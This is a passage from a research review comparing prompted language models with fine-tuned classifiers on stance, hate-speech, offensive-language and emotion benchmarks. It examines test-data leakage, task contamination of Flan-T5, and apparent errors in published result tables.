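| 30 January | +12.46 | +8.6 | not tested | not tested |
| 13 February | +6.1 | +1.89 | +0.74 | +0.26 |

The large January gains have no counterpart on P-Stance. The February results give the fair comparison between the datasets, and there the difference is much smaller, at less than two points in macro-F1.

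Scores could rise simply because the model improved. Aiyappa and colleagues doubt this explanation because OpenAI's updates at the time mostly made ChatGPT more restricted, and users complained that it had become less impressive. They admit that this evidence is anecdotal, and a model can become less impressive in conversation while getting better at choosing labels.

Leakage through use doesn't explain the pattern well either. The December evaluation had exposed both datasets, so scores on P-Stance should also have improved, but they hardly changed. Scores on SemEval-2016 also fell between January and February, when leaked data should have been accumulating. Aiyappa and colleagues suggest that the model may have forgotten some of what it had learned. That is possible, but accepting it would make almost any result compatible with leakage.

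Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which allowed the model to answer "neutral" on SemEval-2016 but required it to choose a side on P-Stance. If an update made ChatGPT answer "neutral" less often, its score could change on SemEval-2016 and stay the same on P-Stance. Counting the neutral answers from each version would show whether this happened.

The measurements were also rough. In January, Aiyappa and colleagues typed tweets by hand, many into the same chat, so earlier tweets could have influenced later answers. In February, they used a program that opened a new chat for each tweet. It was also unclear which of the two scores in the December evaluation was micro-F1 and which was macro-F1. If they guessed wrong, the February gains on SemEval-2016 become about 4.8 and 3.2 points. They conclude that their results neither prove nor disprove leakage, though the experiment does show that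 an outsider could not rule it out.

### How much test data researchers gave away

The survey *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* traced the 4.7 million exposed samples to 90 papers, 42% of those it judged relevant. All 90 used ChatGPT's web interface. OpenAI's policy let it train on conversations held there but, from March 2023, not on data sent through its API. Most of the leaks happened before OpenAI offered an API for ChatGPT, but some researchers kept using the website until at least September 2023, often because it was free. The prompts in several papers included labelled examples, which are the most damaging kind of leak.

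These figures describe what OpenAI was allowed to train on, which may be much more than it did train on. The survey also counted a whole dataset as used if a paper didn't mention a sample. But it could count only experiments that researchers wrote up, and they seldom report the prompts they try beforehand.

The survey lists both P-Stance and the SemEval-2016 stance data as almost completely exposed, which is further reason to doubt that leakage explains why scores improved on only one of them. Among datasets closer to hate speech, it puts the exposed share of the Implicit Hate Corpus at between 5% and 50%, and that of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing whether models produce abusive text, at between 50% and 95%. HatEval and OLID are not on the list. Bauer's group did send both to OpenAI, but through the API and months after the date of the GPT-4 version they tested, so their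 prompts cannot have contaminated that version.

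## Two studies from 2023 with opposite verdicts on prompting

Zampieri and colleagues, who had organised the OffensEval contests, concluded in *OffensEval 2023* that prompted large language models generally trail the best contest entries at classifying abusive posts. Guo, Hu and colleagues concluded in *An Investigation of Large Language Models for Real-World Hate Speech Detection*, posted in the first week of January 2024, that ChatGPT often beats earlier classifiers. The two groups disagree mostly because they compared the models with different classifiers and tested them on different posts.

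### Six open models on the OffensEval test sets

Zampieri and colleagues tested six publicly downloadable models without giving them labelled examples. Their prompt began with OLID's definition of offensive language, almost word for word, then asked for a one-word answer and ended with "The comment is" for the model to complete. The models were therefore given the annotators' rule, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not in Bauer's main experiment.

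The table gives macro-F1. On both test sets 28% of the tweets are offensive, so a program that never flags anything scores 0.42.

| Model | 2019 test set (OLID) | 2020 English test set |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 0.829 | 0.920 |
| Third place | 0.814 | 0.918 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.793 | 0.910 |
| Llama 2 | 0.715 | 0.874 |
| Falcon | 0.648 | 0.734 |
| MPT | 0.547 | 0.736 |
| hateBERT | 0.507 | 0.552 |
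| T0 | 0.430 | 0.397 |
| fBERT | 0.329 | 0.338 |
| RedPajama | 0.267 | 0.375 |

Flan-T5, a Google model, came close to the winners. Its 2019 score was just below the 0.800 of the organisers' baseline, an older kind of neural network that would have placed tenth among 104 entries. It would also have narrowly missed the top ten in 2020, when those entries scored between 0.913 and 0.920. Llama 2 did respectably on the 2020 tweets. T0, fBERT and RedPajama, at the bottom of the table, were no better, or barely better, than a program that never flags anything.

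The 2019 test set is the one TweetEval uses, so these scores can be compared with those from Bauer's group. GPT-4 scored 77.0 on it without examples and GPT-3.5 scored 72.6. Flan-T5 beat both, although the version tested here has under a billion weights and is the smallest of the six models. The definition in the prompt may have helped, but the other five models were given it too and all scored below GPT-3.5. Flan-T5's training, described below, is a better explanation.

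The 2020 tweets seem to be easier, since Llama 2 scored 16 points higher on them and MPT scored 19 points higher. *SOLID* (2020), which introduced the data for the 2020 English contest, warns that OLID might be biased towards offensive language because its makers collected tweets by keyword. Many of those keywords were political, and annotators tend to disagree about heated political tweets.

Flan-T5 was the only model that supported any of the contest's other languages, and it did badly in them. It scored 0.530 in Arabic, 0.532 in Greek and 0.451 in Turkish, while the contest winners scored 0.902, 0.852 and 0.826. A program that never flags anything would score 0.444 on the Turkish set. Zampieri's group attributes the low scores to a shortage of training data in those languages.

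### Why hateBERT and fBERT scored so low

Neither hateBERT nor fBERT had been fine-tuned on the task in the usual sense, although the survey calls them "task fine-tuned" and describes their low scores as surprising. Both are versions of BERT with extra training, hateBERT on comments from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse and fBERT on about 1.4 million offensive tweets from SOLID. This training teaches a model the vocabulary of abuse, but not how to output a label.

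To get labels anyway, Zampieri's group used each model to convert the tweet into a list of numbers $\mathbf{t}$ and each label's name into another list $\mathbf{l}$. The tweet then received the label with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{t}, \mathbf{l}) = \frac{\mathbf{t} \cdot \mathbf{l}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert \, \lVert\mathbf{l}\rVert}$$

This measures whether the two lists point in the same direction. BERT's training does not particularly make the list for an insult point the same way as the list for the word "offensive", which describes the insult but rarely occurs in it. The choice between two labels may then depend on something irrelevant, such as the length of the tweet.

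These two rows are therefore not evidence about fine-tuned models. The winner of the 2019 contest was a BERT model properly fine-tuned on OLID's training tweets in only two passes through the data, and seven of the top ten teams used BERT.

### ChatGPT against two older classifiers

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on four English datasets and one Chinese dataset. On the English datasets, they compared it with two fine-tuned models. For this comparison, they simply asked GPT-3.5 whether the comment was hate speech, with the options "a. Yes" and "b. No". The scores here are F1 for the hateful class, not macro-F1.

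| Dataset | Posts | Hateful | BERT | RoBERTa | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (several target groups) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| COVID-HATE (anti-Asian hate) | 1,000 | 500 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| CallMeSexist (sexism) | 1,000 | 429 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| USElectionHate (2020 US election) | 600 | 59 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| All four together | 4,600 | 1,988 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

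ChatGPT and RoBERTa perform about equally well over all the posts. ChatGPT has slightly higher accuracy, 0.77 against 0.75, and a higher F1 on three of the four datasets, though its lead on COVID-HATE is only one point.

The paper's headline result is a relative improvement of 7.9% to 24.2% on HateXplain, or 6 F1 points over RoBERTa and 16 over BERT. The gain over BERT means little, because half of the HateXplain sample is hateful and a program that flagged every post would have an F1 of 0.67, a point above BERT. BERT's score is oddly low for a model fine-tuned on HateXplain itself. HateXplain has three labels (hateful, offensive and normal), so if BERT had learned all three, some of its answers would not have fit a yes-or-no test. The paper does not explain how it would have counted those answers.

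The paper calls RoBERTa's training dataset HateCheck but cites a different one, made up of posts written to fool classifiers. Neither dataset is among the four test sets, so RoBERTa, like ChatGPT, was labelling posts from unfamiliar collections.

Two rows of the results also seem to have been swapped. A classifier's accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ together determine the share $h$ of hateful posts in the sample. Its errors are the hateful posts it misses, $h(1-R)$, plus the harmless ones it flags, $hR(1/P - 1)$, which gives

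$$h = \frac{1 - A}{1 - 2R + R/P}$$

ChatGPT's figures in the COVID-HATE row, 0.81, 0.78 and 0.77, imply that about 42% of the posts were hateful, but the actual share in that sample was half. Its figures in the CallMeSexist row, 0.62, 0.81 and 0.31, imply 50%, but the actual share was 43%. The figures for BERT and RoBERTa show the same swap between the two rows.

If the rows are swapped, ChatGPT did well on sexist tweets and missed about 70% of the anti-Asian ones, the reverse of what the paper reports. The totals would stay the same, but the paper would no longer support the claim that ChatGPT is weak at detecting sexism.

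### What the prompts changed

Guo's group compared four prompts on the HateXplain sample. The last column below follows from the precision and recall.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless posts flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 | about 370 |
| With a definition of hate speech | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.81 | about 390 |
| With ten labelled examples | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.79 | about 480 |
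| With the same examples, each with reasons | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 | about 240 |

All four prompts catch nearly every hateful post and differ mainly in how many harmless ones they flag. Over-flagging was also GPT-3.5's main fault on HatEval.

Guo's definition made almost no difference, whereas HatEval's raised GPT-3.5's score by 29 points in Bauer's experiment. Guo's definition lists race, religion, sex, disability and similar attributes, and GPT-3.5 presumably already classified attacks on these grounds as hate speech. HatEval's definition restricts hate speech to two target groups, a restriction the model could not have applied without being given the definition.

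Guo's group drew the ten examples, five hateful and five harmless posts, at random from HateXplain. They suspect that ten were too few to represent the many kinds of hate speech. That can't be the whole explanation, because the most successful prompt used the same ten posts and only added a reason to each answer. This is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked reasoning and the model writes out its own before answering. In the one example the paper prints in full, the reason identifies the group under attack and the words that attack it. A model that has to name a target before labelling a post hateful may be less likely to flag one that is merely crude.

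With only one draw of ten examples, this is as hard to generalise as the few-shot results from Bauer's group. The order of the prompts also changed on the Chinese dataset, which consists of comments about women from the social network Weibo. There the chain-of-thought prompt had the lowest F1, 0.34, and caught only 21% of the sexist comments, while the plain examples had the highest, 0.55. Guo's group suggests that reasoning steps in English may have confused the model. (Two of the four accuracies reported for this dataset are too high for a half-sexist sample, so the figures may contain other errors.)

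### Why the verdicts differ

| | OffensEval 2023 | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | Six open models of at most about 7 billion weights | GPT-3.5 |
| Opponents | Contest entries trained for the same contest | RoBERTa trained on another dataset, BERT trained on HateXplain |
| Main measure | Macro-F1 | F1 for the hateful class |
| Share of abusive posts (English) | 28% | 50%, 50%, 43% and 10% |
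| Test posts | Complete contest test sets | Samples, some without the difficult categories |

The verdicts probably differ mainly because the studies compared prompted models with different classifiers. The OffensEval entries had been trained on tweets collected for the same contest and labelled under the same scheme, an advantage Guo's RoBERTa lacked. A prompted model can easily beat a classifier trained on another dataset and lose to one trained on data like the test set, so both verdicts can be right. OffensEval 2023 is the more relevant comparison for a team that will have its own labelled posts.

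Guo's test posts were also easier in one respect, because the group removed the posts that a classifier is most likely to get wrong. It dropped every HateXplain post labelled "offensive", the middle category between hateful and normal. It also left out the counterspeech in COVID-HATE, meaning posts that object to anti-Asian hate and may well repeat its words, whereas OffensEval's test sets keep their borderline tweets.

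ChatGPT's 0.82 on HateXplain is also not comparable to the OffensEval winner's 0.829, because the two scores are different measures. ChatGPT caught 95% of the hateful posts and flagged about 37% of the harmless ones. If it had the same error rates on a test set with OLID's proportions, its F1 for the abusive class would be 0.65 and its macro-F1 would be 0.71. Llama 2 also scored 0.71 on OLID in Bauer's experiment, and GPT-3.5 scored close to that. The match is partly luck, since the posts are different, but it suggests that the two studies' measurements differ much less than their conclusions.

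The measure can also make ChatGPT look worse. On USElectionHate, its F1 of 0.33 corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 0.64, because it labelled nearly all the harmless tweets correctly. Its accuracy of 0.91 is only slightly higher than the 0.90 that a program would have scored by never flagging anything.

### Flan-T5 on eight hate-speech datasets

Flan-T5 also did well in a third study from 2023. In *Respectful or Toxic?*, Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023) tested a larger version, with about 3 billion weights, by asking it to classify each text as "respectful" or "toxic". They had chosen these two words by trying 25 pairs on older BERT-type models and scoring the answers against the labels of the same eight datasets. Strictly speaking, this selection used labelled data, though they did not tune the words for Flan-T5.

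The table gives macro-F1. mT0 is another model trained to follow instructions, and Perspective API is a widely used commercial toxicity detector.

| Dataset | Flan-T5 | mT0 | Perspective API | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 83.3 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 91.3 |
| Dynabench | 58.1 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 61.5 | 56.1 | 62.4 | 59.6 |
| HatEval | 65.4 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 71.0 |
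| HateXplain | 67.1 | 56.7 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| MHS | 79.4 | 74.7 | 87.9 | 90.5 |
| MLMA | 54.4 | 45.0 | 43.9 | 47.5 |
| HSHP | 64.4 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 76.8 |

Flan-T5 beat Perspective API on six datasets and beat the fine-tuned RoBERTa model on three. One of those three is MLMA, where RoBERTa's score is low enough to suggest that it gave almost every tweet the same label.

On HatEval, the verdict depended heavily on the test. For this table, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts, so the fine-tuned model was trained and tested on the same mix of tweets, and it beat prompting by more than five points. In a separate comparison, they reused the set-up of an earlier study, in which a fine-tuned multilingual model had scored only 41.6 on English HatEval. Flan-T5 scored 65.3 with prompting, about 24 points higher. Its score was almost the same in both experiments because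 neither experiment trained it on HatEval's training tweets.

GPT-4 also scored 65 on HatEval, which made Bauer's group suspect that the model had been trained on the dataset. The same suspicion is easier to check for Flan-T5, because much of its training data is public.

### What Flan-T5 had already practised

Google made Flan-T5 by fine-tuning an existing model, T5, on more than a thousand tasks phrased as instructions. For these tasks, Google drew on earlier public collections, including *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), which has 1,616 tasks contributed by 88 volunteers and students, with up to 6,500 items each. Every task has a definition and usually a few worked examples, and every item has an input and the expected answer. Contributors who used an existing dataset were encouraged to copy the instructions given to its original annotators, so the collection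 can pass on annotation guidelines as well as labels.

Several of the tasks are about abuse. The HatEval file described earlier, which Hugging Face hosts as task 333, follows the template that Wang and colleagues print, but its worked examples have no explanations. Hugging Face's *task1502 hatexplain classification* does the same for HateXplain, with all three labels. Lots-of-LoRAs' *task1606_ethos_text_classification* contains posts from ETHOS, another hate-speech dataset, and links to the Super-NaturalInstructions paper. Two more Hugging Face tasks, *task328 jigsaw classification insult* and *task325 jigsaw classification identity attack*, use online comments labelled for insults and for attacks on identity.

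The collection's public task list also includes task286_olid_offense_judgment, which is built from OLID, so Flan-T5's 0.793 on the 2019 test set is doubtful as a zero-shot result. The comparison with the contest entries is still fair if the task file holds only training tweets, because the entries were trained on those tweets too. If the file also holds test tweets, the score itself is suspect.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues note that Flan-T5 "has been trained for toxic language detection" and credit this training for its good results. They still call the results zero-shot, although this is a clear case of task contamination. On all eight datasets, Flan-T5 is closer to a model fine-tuned on a mixture of existing abuse datasets and prompted in natural language than to a zero-shot classifier.

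For HatEval and HateXplain, the problem may be label contamination, which is worse than practice. Plaza-del-Arco's experiment used every post in each dataset for testing, so any post in the task files would also have been a test post, whether the volunteers took it from the training set or the test set. At 6,500 items per task, the files could include up to half of HatEval's 13,000 English tweets and a third of HateXplain's 20,148 posts. If Google trained on these files, the model had already seen those posts with their labels.

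The scores give little sign that Flan-T5 remembered the labels, though. If it had memorised half of HatEval and got 95% of those tweets right, an overall accuracy of 65% would mean it got only 35% of the others right, which is worse than guessing. This is only a rough check, because it treats macro-F1 as accuracy. Flan-T5 also leads mT0 by an average of 9 points on HatEval and HateXplain and by 10 on the other six datasets. Memorised labels should have made the lead bigger on the two datasets known to be in the collection, unless the other six are in it as well.

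General training in recognising abuse explains these results better. It may also explain how Flan-T5 beat GPT-4 on OLID, though in that case the training probably included OLID's own tweets. Zampieri and colleagues leave contamination as a question for future work and say that model developers disclose too little to settle it. For Flan-T5, however, enough is available, because the model, the task files and the test sets are all public. A researcher could match the test posts against the task files and score Flan-T5 separately on the posts it had trained on and those it had not. To measure how much the abuse training helps, the researcher could fine-tune T5 again on the same mixture without the abuse tasks and see how far the scores fall.

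ChatGPT's results can't be checked this way. Guo's group based its strongest claims on HateXplain, which was public by 2020, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-3.5 trained on it or on the task file made from it.

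## Emotion classification by ChatGPT and later models

Emotion classification was one of ChatGPT's weakest tasks in 2023. Bauer's group found that GPT-4 with twelve examples matched the best fine-tuned model on TweetEval's emotion task, but that task has only four classes and one label per tweet. On datasets with more emotions and several labels per text, prompted models scored far below fine-tuned ones, and on some data they still do.

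### Why emotion labels are hard to guess

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) describes the Google dataset of the same name, in which 82 raters labelled 58,009 Reddit comments using 27 emotions plus "neutral". The classes overlap, and ratings for annoyance and anger tended to rise together, as did those for joy and excitement. A model can therefore interpret a comment correctly and still label it "anger" where the raters chose "annoyance".

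Raters could also choose several emotions, and 17% of the comments have more than one label. Three to five people rated each comment, and Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found that they all agreed on only 13.6% of the comments.

The labels record the emotions that readers perceived, rather than what the writer felt. GoEmotions' raters had to identify the emotion that the writer expressed, but they saw each comment without its thread, and nobody asked the writer. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites evidence that more labels fit a comment when its context is missing. A high score on such a dataset therefore shows that a model can predict how one group of readers would label the comments. For GoEmotions, those readers were native English speakers from India.

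Some emotion labels would puzzle most people. A few-shot prompt in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the label "fear" to its first example, a sentence about learning to shower with the elbows tucked in to avoid soaking the room.

Even fine-tuned models do poorly on GoEmotions. Demszky and colleagues' BERT model had a macro-F1 of 46, and five years later a RoBERTa model in *Emo Pillars* reached only 55.

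### A tweet with two labels

The invented tweet "Cried all the way to the airport, but this new job is going to be great" could reasonably be labelled both "sadness" and "optimism", two of TweetEval's four emotions. If all seven annotators choose sadness and two of them also choose optimism, the 2018 contest's rule gives the tweet both labels, and TweetEval's filter removes it. If only one of the seven also chooses optimism, the tweet enters the benchmark labelled only "sadness".

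Under single-label scoring, a model that answers "optimism" when the correct label is sadness lowers its F1 scores for both classes, because the answer counts as a miss for sadness and a false alarm for optimism. Multi-label scoring, the usual method for GoEmotions, instead treats each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question, computes an F1 score for each and averages the scores.

| Model's answer | Benchmark label: sadness | Benchmark labels: sadness and optimism |
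|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Correct | One hit, one miss |
| Optimism | One miss, one false alarm | One hit, one miss |
| Both | Not allowed | Two hits |

If a fifth of a single-label benchmark consisted of tweets with two plausible readings, and a model chose a different reading from the annotators half the time, it would lose ten points of accuracy even though most readers would accept its answers. A fine-tuned model would lose less, because it learns from its training tweets which reading the annotators usually prefer. Multi-label scoring can give credit for both readings, but the model also has to decide how many emotions to name. Naming every plausible one raises recall and lowers precision.

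### ChatGPT in early 2023

Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with specialised models on 25 language tasks, eight of which they class as emotional. The table gives macro-F1 for four of those eight.

| Dataset | Labels | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 28 | 25.6 | 23.1 | 52.8 |
| ClarinEmo (emotions in Polish opinions) | 11 | 53.2 | not tested | 68.0 |
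| PolEmo (sentiment of Polish reviews) | 4 | 44.1 | 41.0 | 76.4 |
| TweetEmoji (guessing a tweet's emoji) | 20 | 18.2 | not tested | 32.2 |

On average, ChatGPT scored 53% below the specialised models on the emotional tasks and 13% below them on the rest. But five of the eight emotional tasks use GoEmotions, so the 53% figure mostly reflects that one dataset.

The GoEmotions prompt also differed slightly from the raters' task, because it asked which emotions the comment would arouse in most readers, while the raters had judged which emotions the writer expressed. A comment about being lonely, for example, expresses sadness but may arouse caring, and both are GoEmotions labels. However, the prompt also told ChatGPT how many labels to give, which made the task easier. Four other prompts scored between 21.8 and 26.4, so rewording did little to close the gap.

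Two experienced annotators then reviewed 100 GoEmotions comments on which ChatGPT and the raters disagreed. They accepted ChatGPT's answer for 73 of them and the raters' answer for 61, including 45 for which they accepted both. ChatGPT's accuracy on the whole sample was about 20%. If the 100 comments were typical, the experts would have accepted roughly

$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.73 \approx 0.78$$

of all its answers. That is much better than a macro-F1 of 26 suggests, although accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing one. It also doesn't put ChatGPT ahead of the fine-tuned model, since the experts did not review that model's errors.

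Kocoń and colleagues also tried to adapt ChatGPT to individual raters. They asked it to predict one rater's labels, first with no information about the rater and then with one, two or three comments the rater had already labelled.

| Earlier comments shown | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 23.7 |
| 1 | 21.6% | 19.0 |
| 2 | 22.7% | 20.3 |
| 3 | 23.6% | 23.4 |

The paper presents this as a significant gain, but only accuracy improved, with about 50 more correct answers out of roughly 1,140. Macro-F1 dropped with the first example and then recovered. The examples may have helped with common emotions but hurt with rare ones, which count as much as common ones in macro-F1. Three comments can also cover only a few of the 28 labels, so they can't show how a rater uses the rest.

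Contamination doesn't seem to have helped ChatGPT much in emotion classification. Kocoń's group thought it highly probable that ChatGPT had trained on GoEmotions, yet it did very badly on that dataset. It came closer to the specialised model on ClarinEmo, which was unpublished, so its labels could not have leaked. The two results are not strictly comparable, however, because ClarinEmo has fewer labels. ClarinEmo may also no longer be an uncontaminated test, because the group sent its texts through ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

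### SemEval-2025 Task 11 and BRIGHTER

Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHTER*, introduced emotion datasets in 28 languages, with nearly 100,000 texts. Many of the languages had few such resources, among them Hausa, Yoruba and Emakhuwa, which is spoken in Mozambique. Fluent speakers marked each text for anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise, and rated the strength of each emotion from 0 to 3. (The English data leave out disgust.)

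An emotion counts if at least two annotators chose it and its average rating is above 0.5. If two of five annotators see slight fear, the average is 0.4 and the text doesn't get the fear label. If one of the two rates the fear as moderate instead, the average is 0.6 and the text gets the label. A prompt that only lists the emotions does not specify this threshold.

The same group used the data for a contest and added Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. As a baseline, reported in *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), the organisers fine-tuned RoBERTa on each language's training texts. The BRIGHTER paper tests five open models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, with eight labelled examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The table combines macro-F1 scores from the two papers.

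| Language | Best of five prompted models | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Contest winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6 | 70.8 | 82.3 |
| German | 59.2 | 64.2 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 77.0 | 83.8 | 90.1 |
| Hindi | 79.7 | 85.5 | 92.6 |
| Hausa | 51.9 | 59.6 | 75.1 |
| Swahili | 33.3 | 22.7 | 38.6 |
| Yoruba | 27.4 | 9.2 | 46.1 |
| Emakhuwa | 20.4 | 12.1 | 32.5 |

In the first five languages, RoBERTa beats the best of the five prompted models by five to eight points, even though choosing the best of five gives prompting an advantage. In the last three, the best prompted model scores higher, probably because RoBERTa's training data before fine-tuning included little text in these languages. RoBERTa's Yoruba score is below 16.5, the score a program would get by always giving the most common answer.

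On the English test set, rewording the prompt changed four models' scores by four to eight points, about the size of the gap to RoBERTa. Adding examples to the prompt also helped, although for most models the benefit levelled off at about four examples.

The most successful team, Pai, combined prompting with fine-tuning and came first in 20 of the 28 languages in the main track. It used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and three smaller models, fine-tuned two of the smaller ones, and merged all the answers with methods such as weighted voting and decision trees. Its score of 82.3 in English therefore does not show how well prompting works on its own.

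Another track barred training data in the target language. A team called Deepwave fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2 on the other languages and scored 79.7 in English on this track, less than three points below the winners of the main track. The labelling rule was the same in every language, so the model could learn it from German posts, for example, and apply it to English ones.

These datasets were much newer than GoEmotions when the models were tested on them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, before the organisers published their papers, so the test labels are unlikely to have been in the training data. Some of the texts were older, because the Hausa and Romanian sets, among others, draw on existing datasets. Annotators wrote almost all the Hindi and Marathi texts for the project, yet Hindi has the highest prompted score of the 28 languages and Marathi the third highest, so good results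 did not depend on having seen the texts. Most Hindi and Marathi test texts have a single label, which makes them easier to classify.

### Results with models from 2026

By late 2026, prompting had nearly caught up with fine-tuning on a simplified version of the task. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with a small multilingual model fine-tuned separately on each of ten datasets in five languages. GPT-6 Luna chose between joy, sadness, anger and fear, given a short description of each but no examples.

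| Dataset | GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER, German | 85.4 | 71.2 |
| SemEval-2018, English | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| GoEmotions | 56.3 | 77.8 |
| Average of all ten | 70.6 | 71.7 |

The averages differ by one point, but the test sets are too small to rule out a deficit of four points. The averages are also a poor guide to any single dataset, since each method wins by a wide margin on at least one. Copies of the small model fine-tuned on one of the other datasets averaged only 55.3, so for a team without its own labelled texts, prompting was clearly better than using a classifier trained on other data.

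The main problem on GoEmotions seems to be the label "joy". Piccolo and colleagues reduced the dataset to four classes using its official mapping, which merges many positive emotions into "joy". A prompted model has no access to this mapping. Jev, another zero-shot system in the study with a similar score, labelled 475 of the 2,034 "joy" comments as anger or sadness. The other three classes have only 1,070 comments in total, so these errors also greatly lower precision for anger and sadness.

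BRIGHTER's German set has only 1,388 training texts in this version, which may explain the fine-tuned model's low score there, although that model was competitive on two Italian datasets of about the same size. All ten datasets were public when the test was run, so GPT-6 Luna may have trained on any of them. Contamination in general would not explain the pattern, because GoEmotions had been public for much longer than BRIGHTER, yet GPT-6 Luna scored far worse on it. The scores are consistent with a leak of BRIGHTER in particular, but also with a capable model being compared with a poorly trained one.

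The study also left out every text labelled with more than one of the four emotions, such as both sadness and fear. This removed about 30% of the English tweets from SemEval-2018.

In April 2026, prompted models were still well behind a fine-tuned model at classifying emotions with all 28 GoEmotions labels. Inoshita and colleagues had two smaller commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label each of 2,000 comments 40 times, and compared the distribution of answers with that of the raters' votes. On their scale, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.56, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.59, and a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GoEmotions 0.30.

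Disagreement among raters was not the main reason. On comments where all the raters agreed, RoBERTa scored 0.10, while the four prompted models in the study scored between 0.31 and 0.56. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled comments as disapproval or annoyance too often and as neutral too rarely, much as ChatGPT had assigned emotions to neutral comments in 2023. They did best on emotions that people usually name outright, such as gratitude and love.

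However, RoBERTa's lead is probably exaggerated. The 2,000 comments were sampled from the whole GoEmotions corpus, and RoBERTa was trained on the corpus's training set, so its training data probably included many of these comments with their labels. Repeating the comparison on only the official test set would show how much of the lead is real.

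## GPT-5-mini against a small model trained on 36 datasets

Most of the fine-tuned models described so far learned from a single dataset. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (August 2026), Lukas Edman, Daryna Dementieva and Alexander Fraser of the Technical University of Munich trained one small model on nearly all the available English data. Their model, HIPPO, is a version of the open model Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on datasets about hate speech and other abuse. The paper reports 36 datasets but lists only 35. HIPPO averaged 70.3 across 17 test tasks, compared with 68.5 for the best published system on each task and 55.3 for GPT-5-mini prompted without examples.

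### Merging the datasets

Earlier attempts to merge hate-speech datasets reduced every label to "hateful" or "not hateful". Edman's group kept the original labels by turning each one into the answer to a question. Every example starts with an instruction to act as an expert on hate speech and reply only with the answer, followed by the post. For datasets with two labels, the question is whether the text should be classified as, for instance, "hateful". For datasets with more labels, the question lists them as A, B, C and so on, and the model replies with a letter, which worked much better than having it write out the label. Datasets with several levels of labels, such as OLID, become short conversations in which a question about the target follows only if the post is offensive. The same format also works for the few datasets that involve writing, such as rewording a rude comment.

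Many of the datasets come from the same platforms, so the group removed duplicates from the training data. When two examples had the same text and label, they kept one. When copies within a dataset had different labels, they deleted both. When copies from different datasets had different labels, the group first reduced the labels to abusive or not abusive, and if these still conflicted, they kept the abusive label. This last rule applied to only 75 examples. In total they removed 25,147 examples (3.7%), which left 649,761. Nearly a quarter of these come from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and 1.4% come from HatEval.

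They trained the model with QLoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores them in compressed form. For a weight matrix $W$, it learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. If $W$ is a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, it contains four million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain only 128,000 at the rank used for HIPPO (32). Training went through the data three times, adjusting these smaller matrices to make the right answers more probable. It scored the model only on the answers, so HIPPO learned to label the posts rather than to imitate them.

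### Scores on the 17 tasks

Most of the scores below are macro-F1. The Jigsaw score is an average F1 over its labels, the ToxicSpans score measures how much of the marked text overlaps, and the ParaDetox score combines three ratings of the rewritten comment.

| Task | What the model decides or does | HIPPO | GPT-5-mini | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18 A | Misogynous or not | 81.0 | 70.9 | 71.0 |
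| AMI18 B | Type and target of misogyny | 73.4 | 44.4 | 42.9 |
| EDOS A | Sexist or not | 83.7 | 73.0 | 88.4 |
| EDOS B | Broad type of sexism | 71.2 | 41.9 | 73.3 |
| EDOS C | Finer type of sexism | 51.8 | 41.0 | 56.1 |
| HASOC A | Hateful or offensive, or neither | 76.7 | 72.7 | 79.5 |
| HASOC B | Hate, offence or profanity | 58.5 | 54.8 | 54.5 |
| HASOC C | Targeted or not | 52.8 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
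| HatEval A | Hateful or not | 56.8 | 66.8 | 70.8 |
| HatEval B | Individual target or not, aggressive or not | 80.0 | 35.0 | 62.0 |
| HateXplain | Hateful, offensive or normal | 69.5 | 40.8 | 69.9 |
| Jigsaw | Types of toxicity | 80.7 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| OffensEval-2020 A | Offensive or not | 92.8 | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| OffensEval-2020 B | Targeted or not | 66.2 | 67.1 | 74.6 |
| OffensEval-2020 C | Individual, group or other target | 70.3 | 60.7 | 71.5 |
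| ParaDetox | Rewrite a toxic comment | 64.8 | 35.3 | 74.2 |
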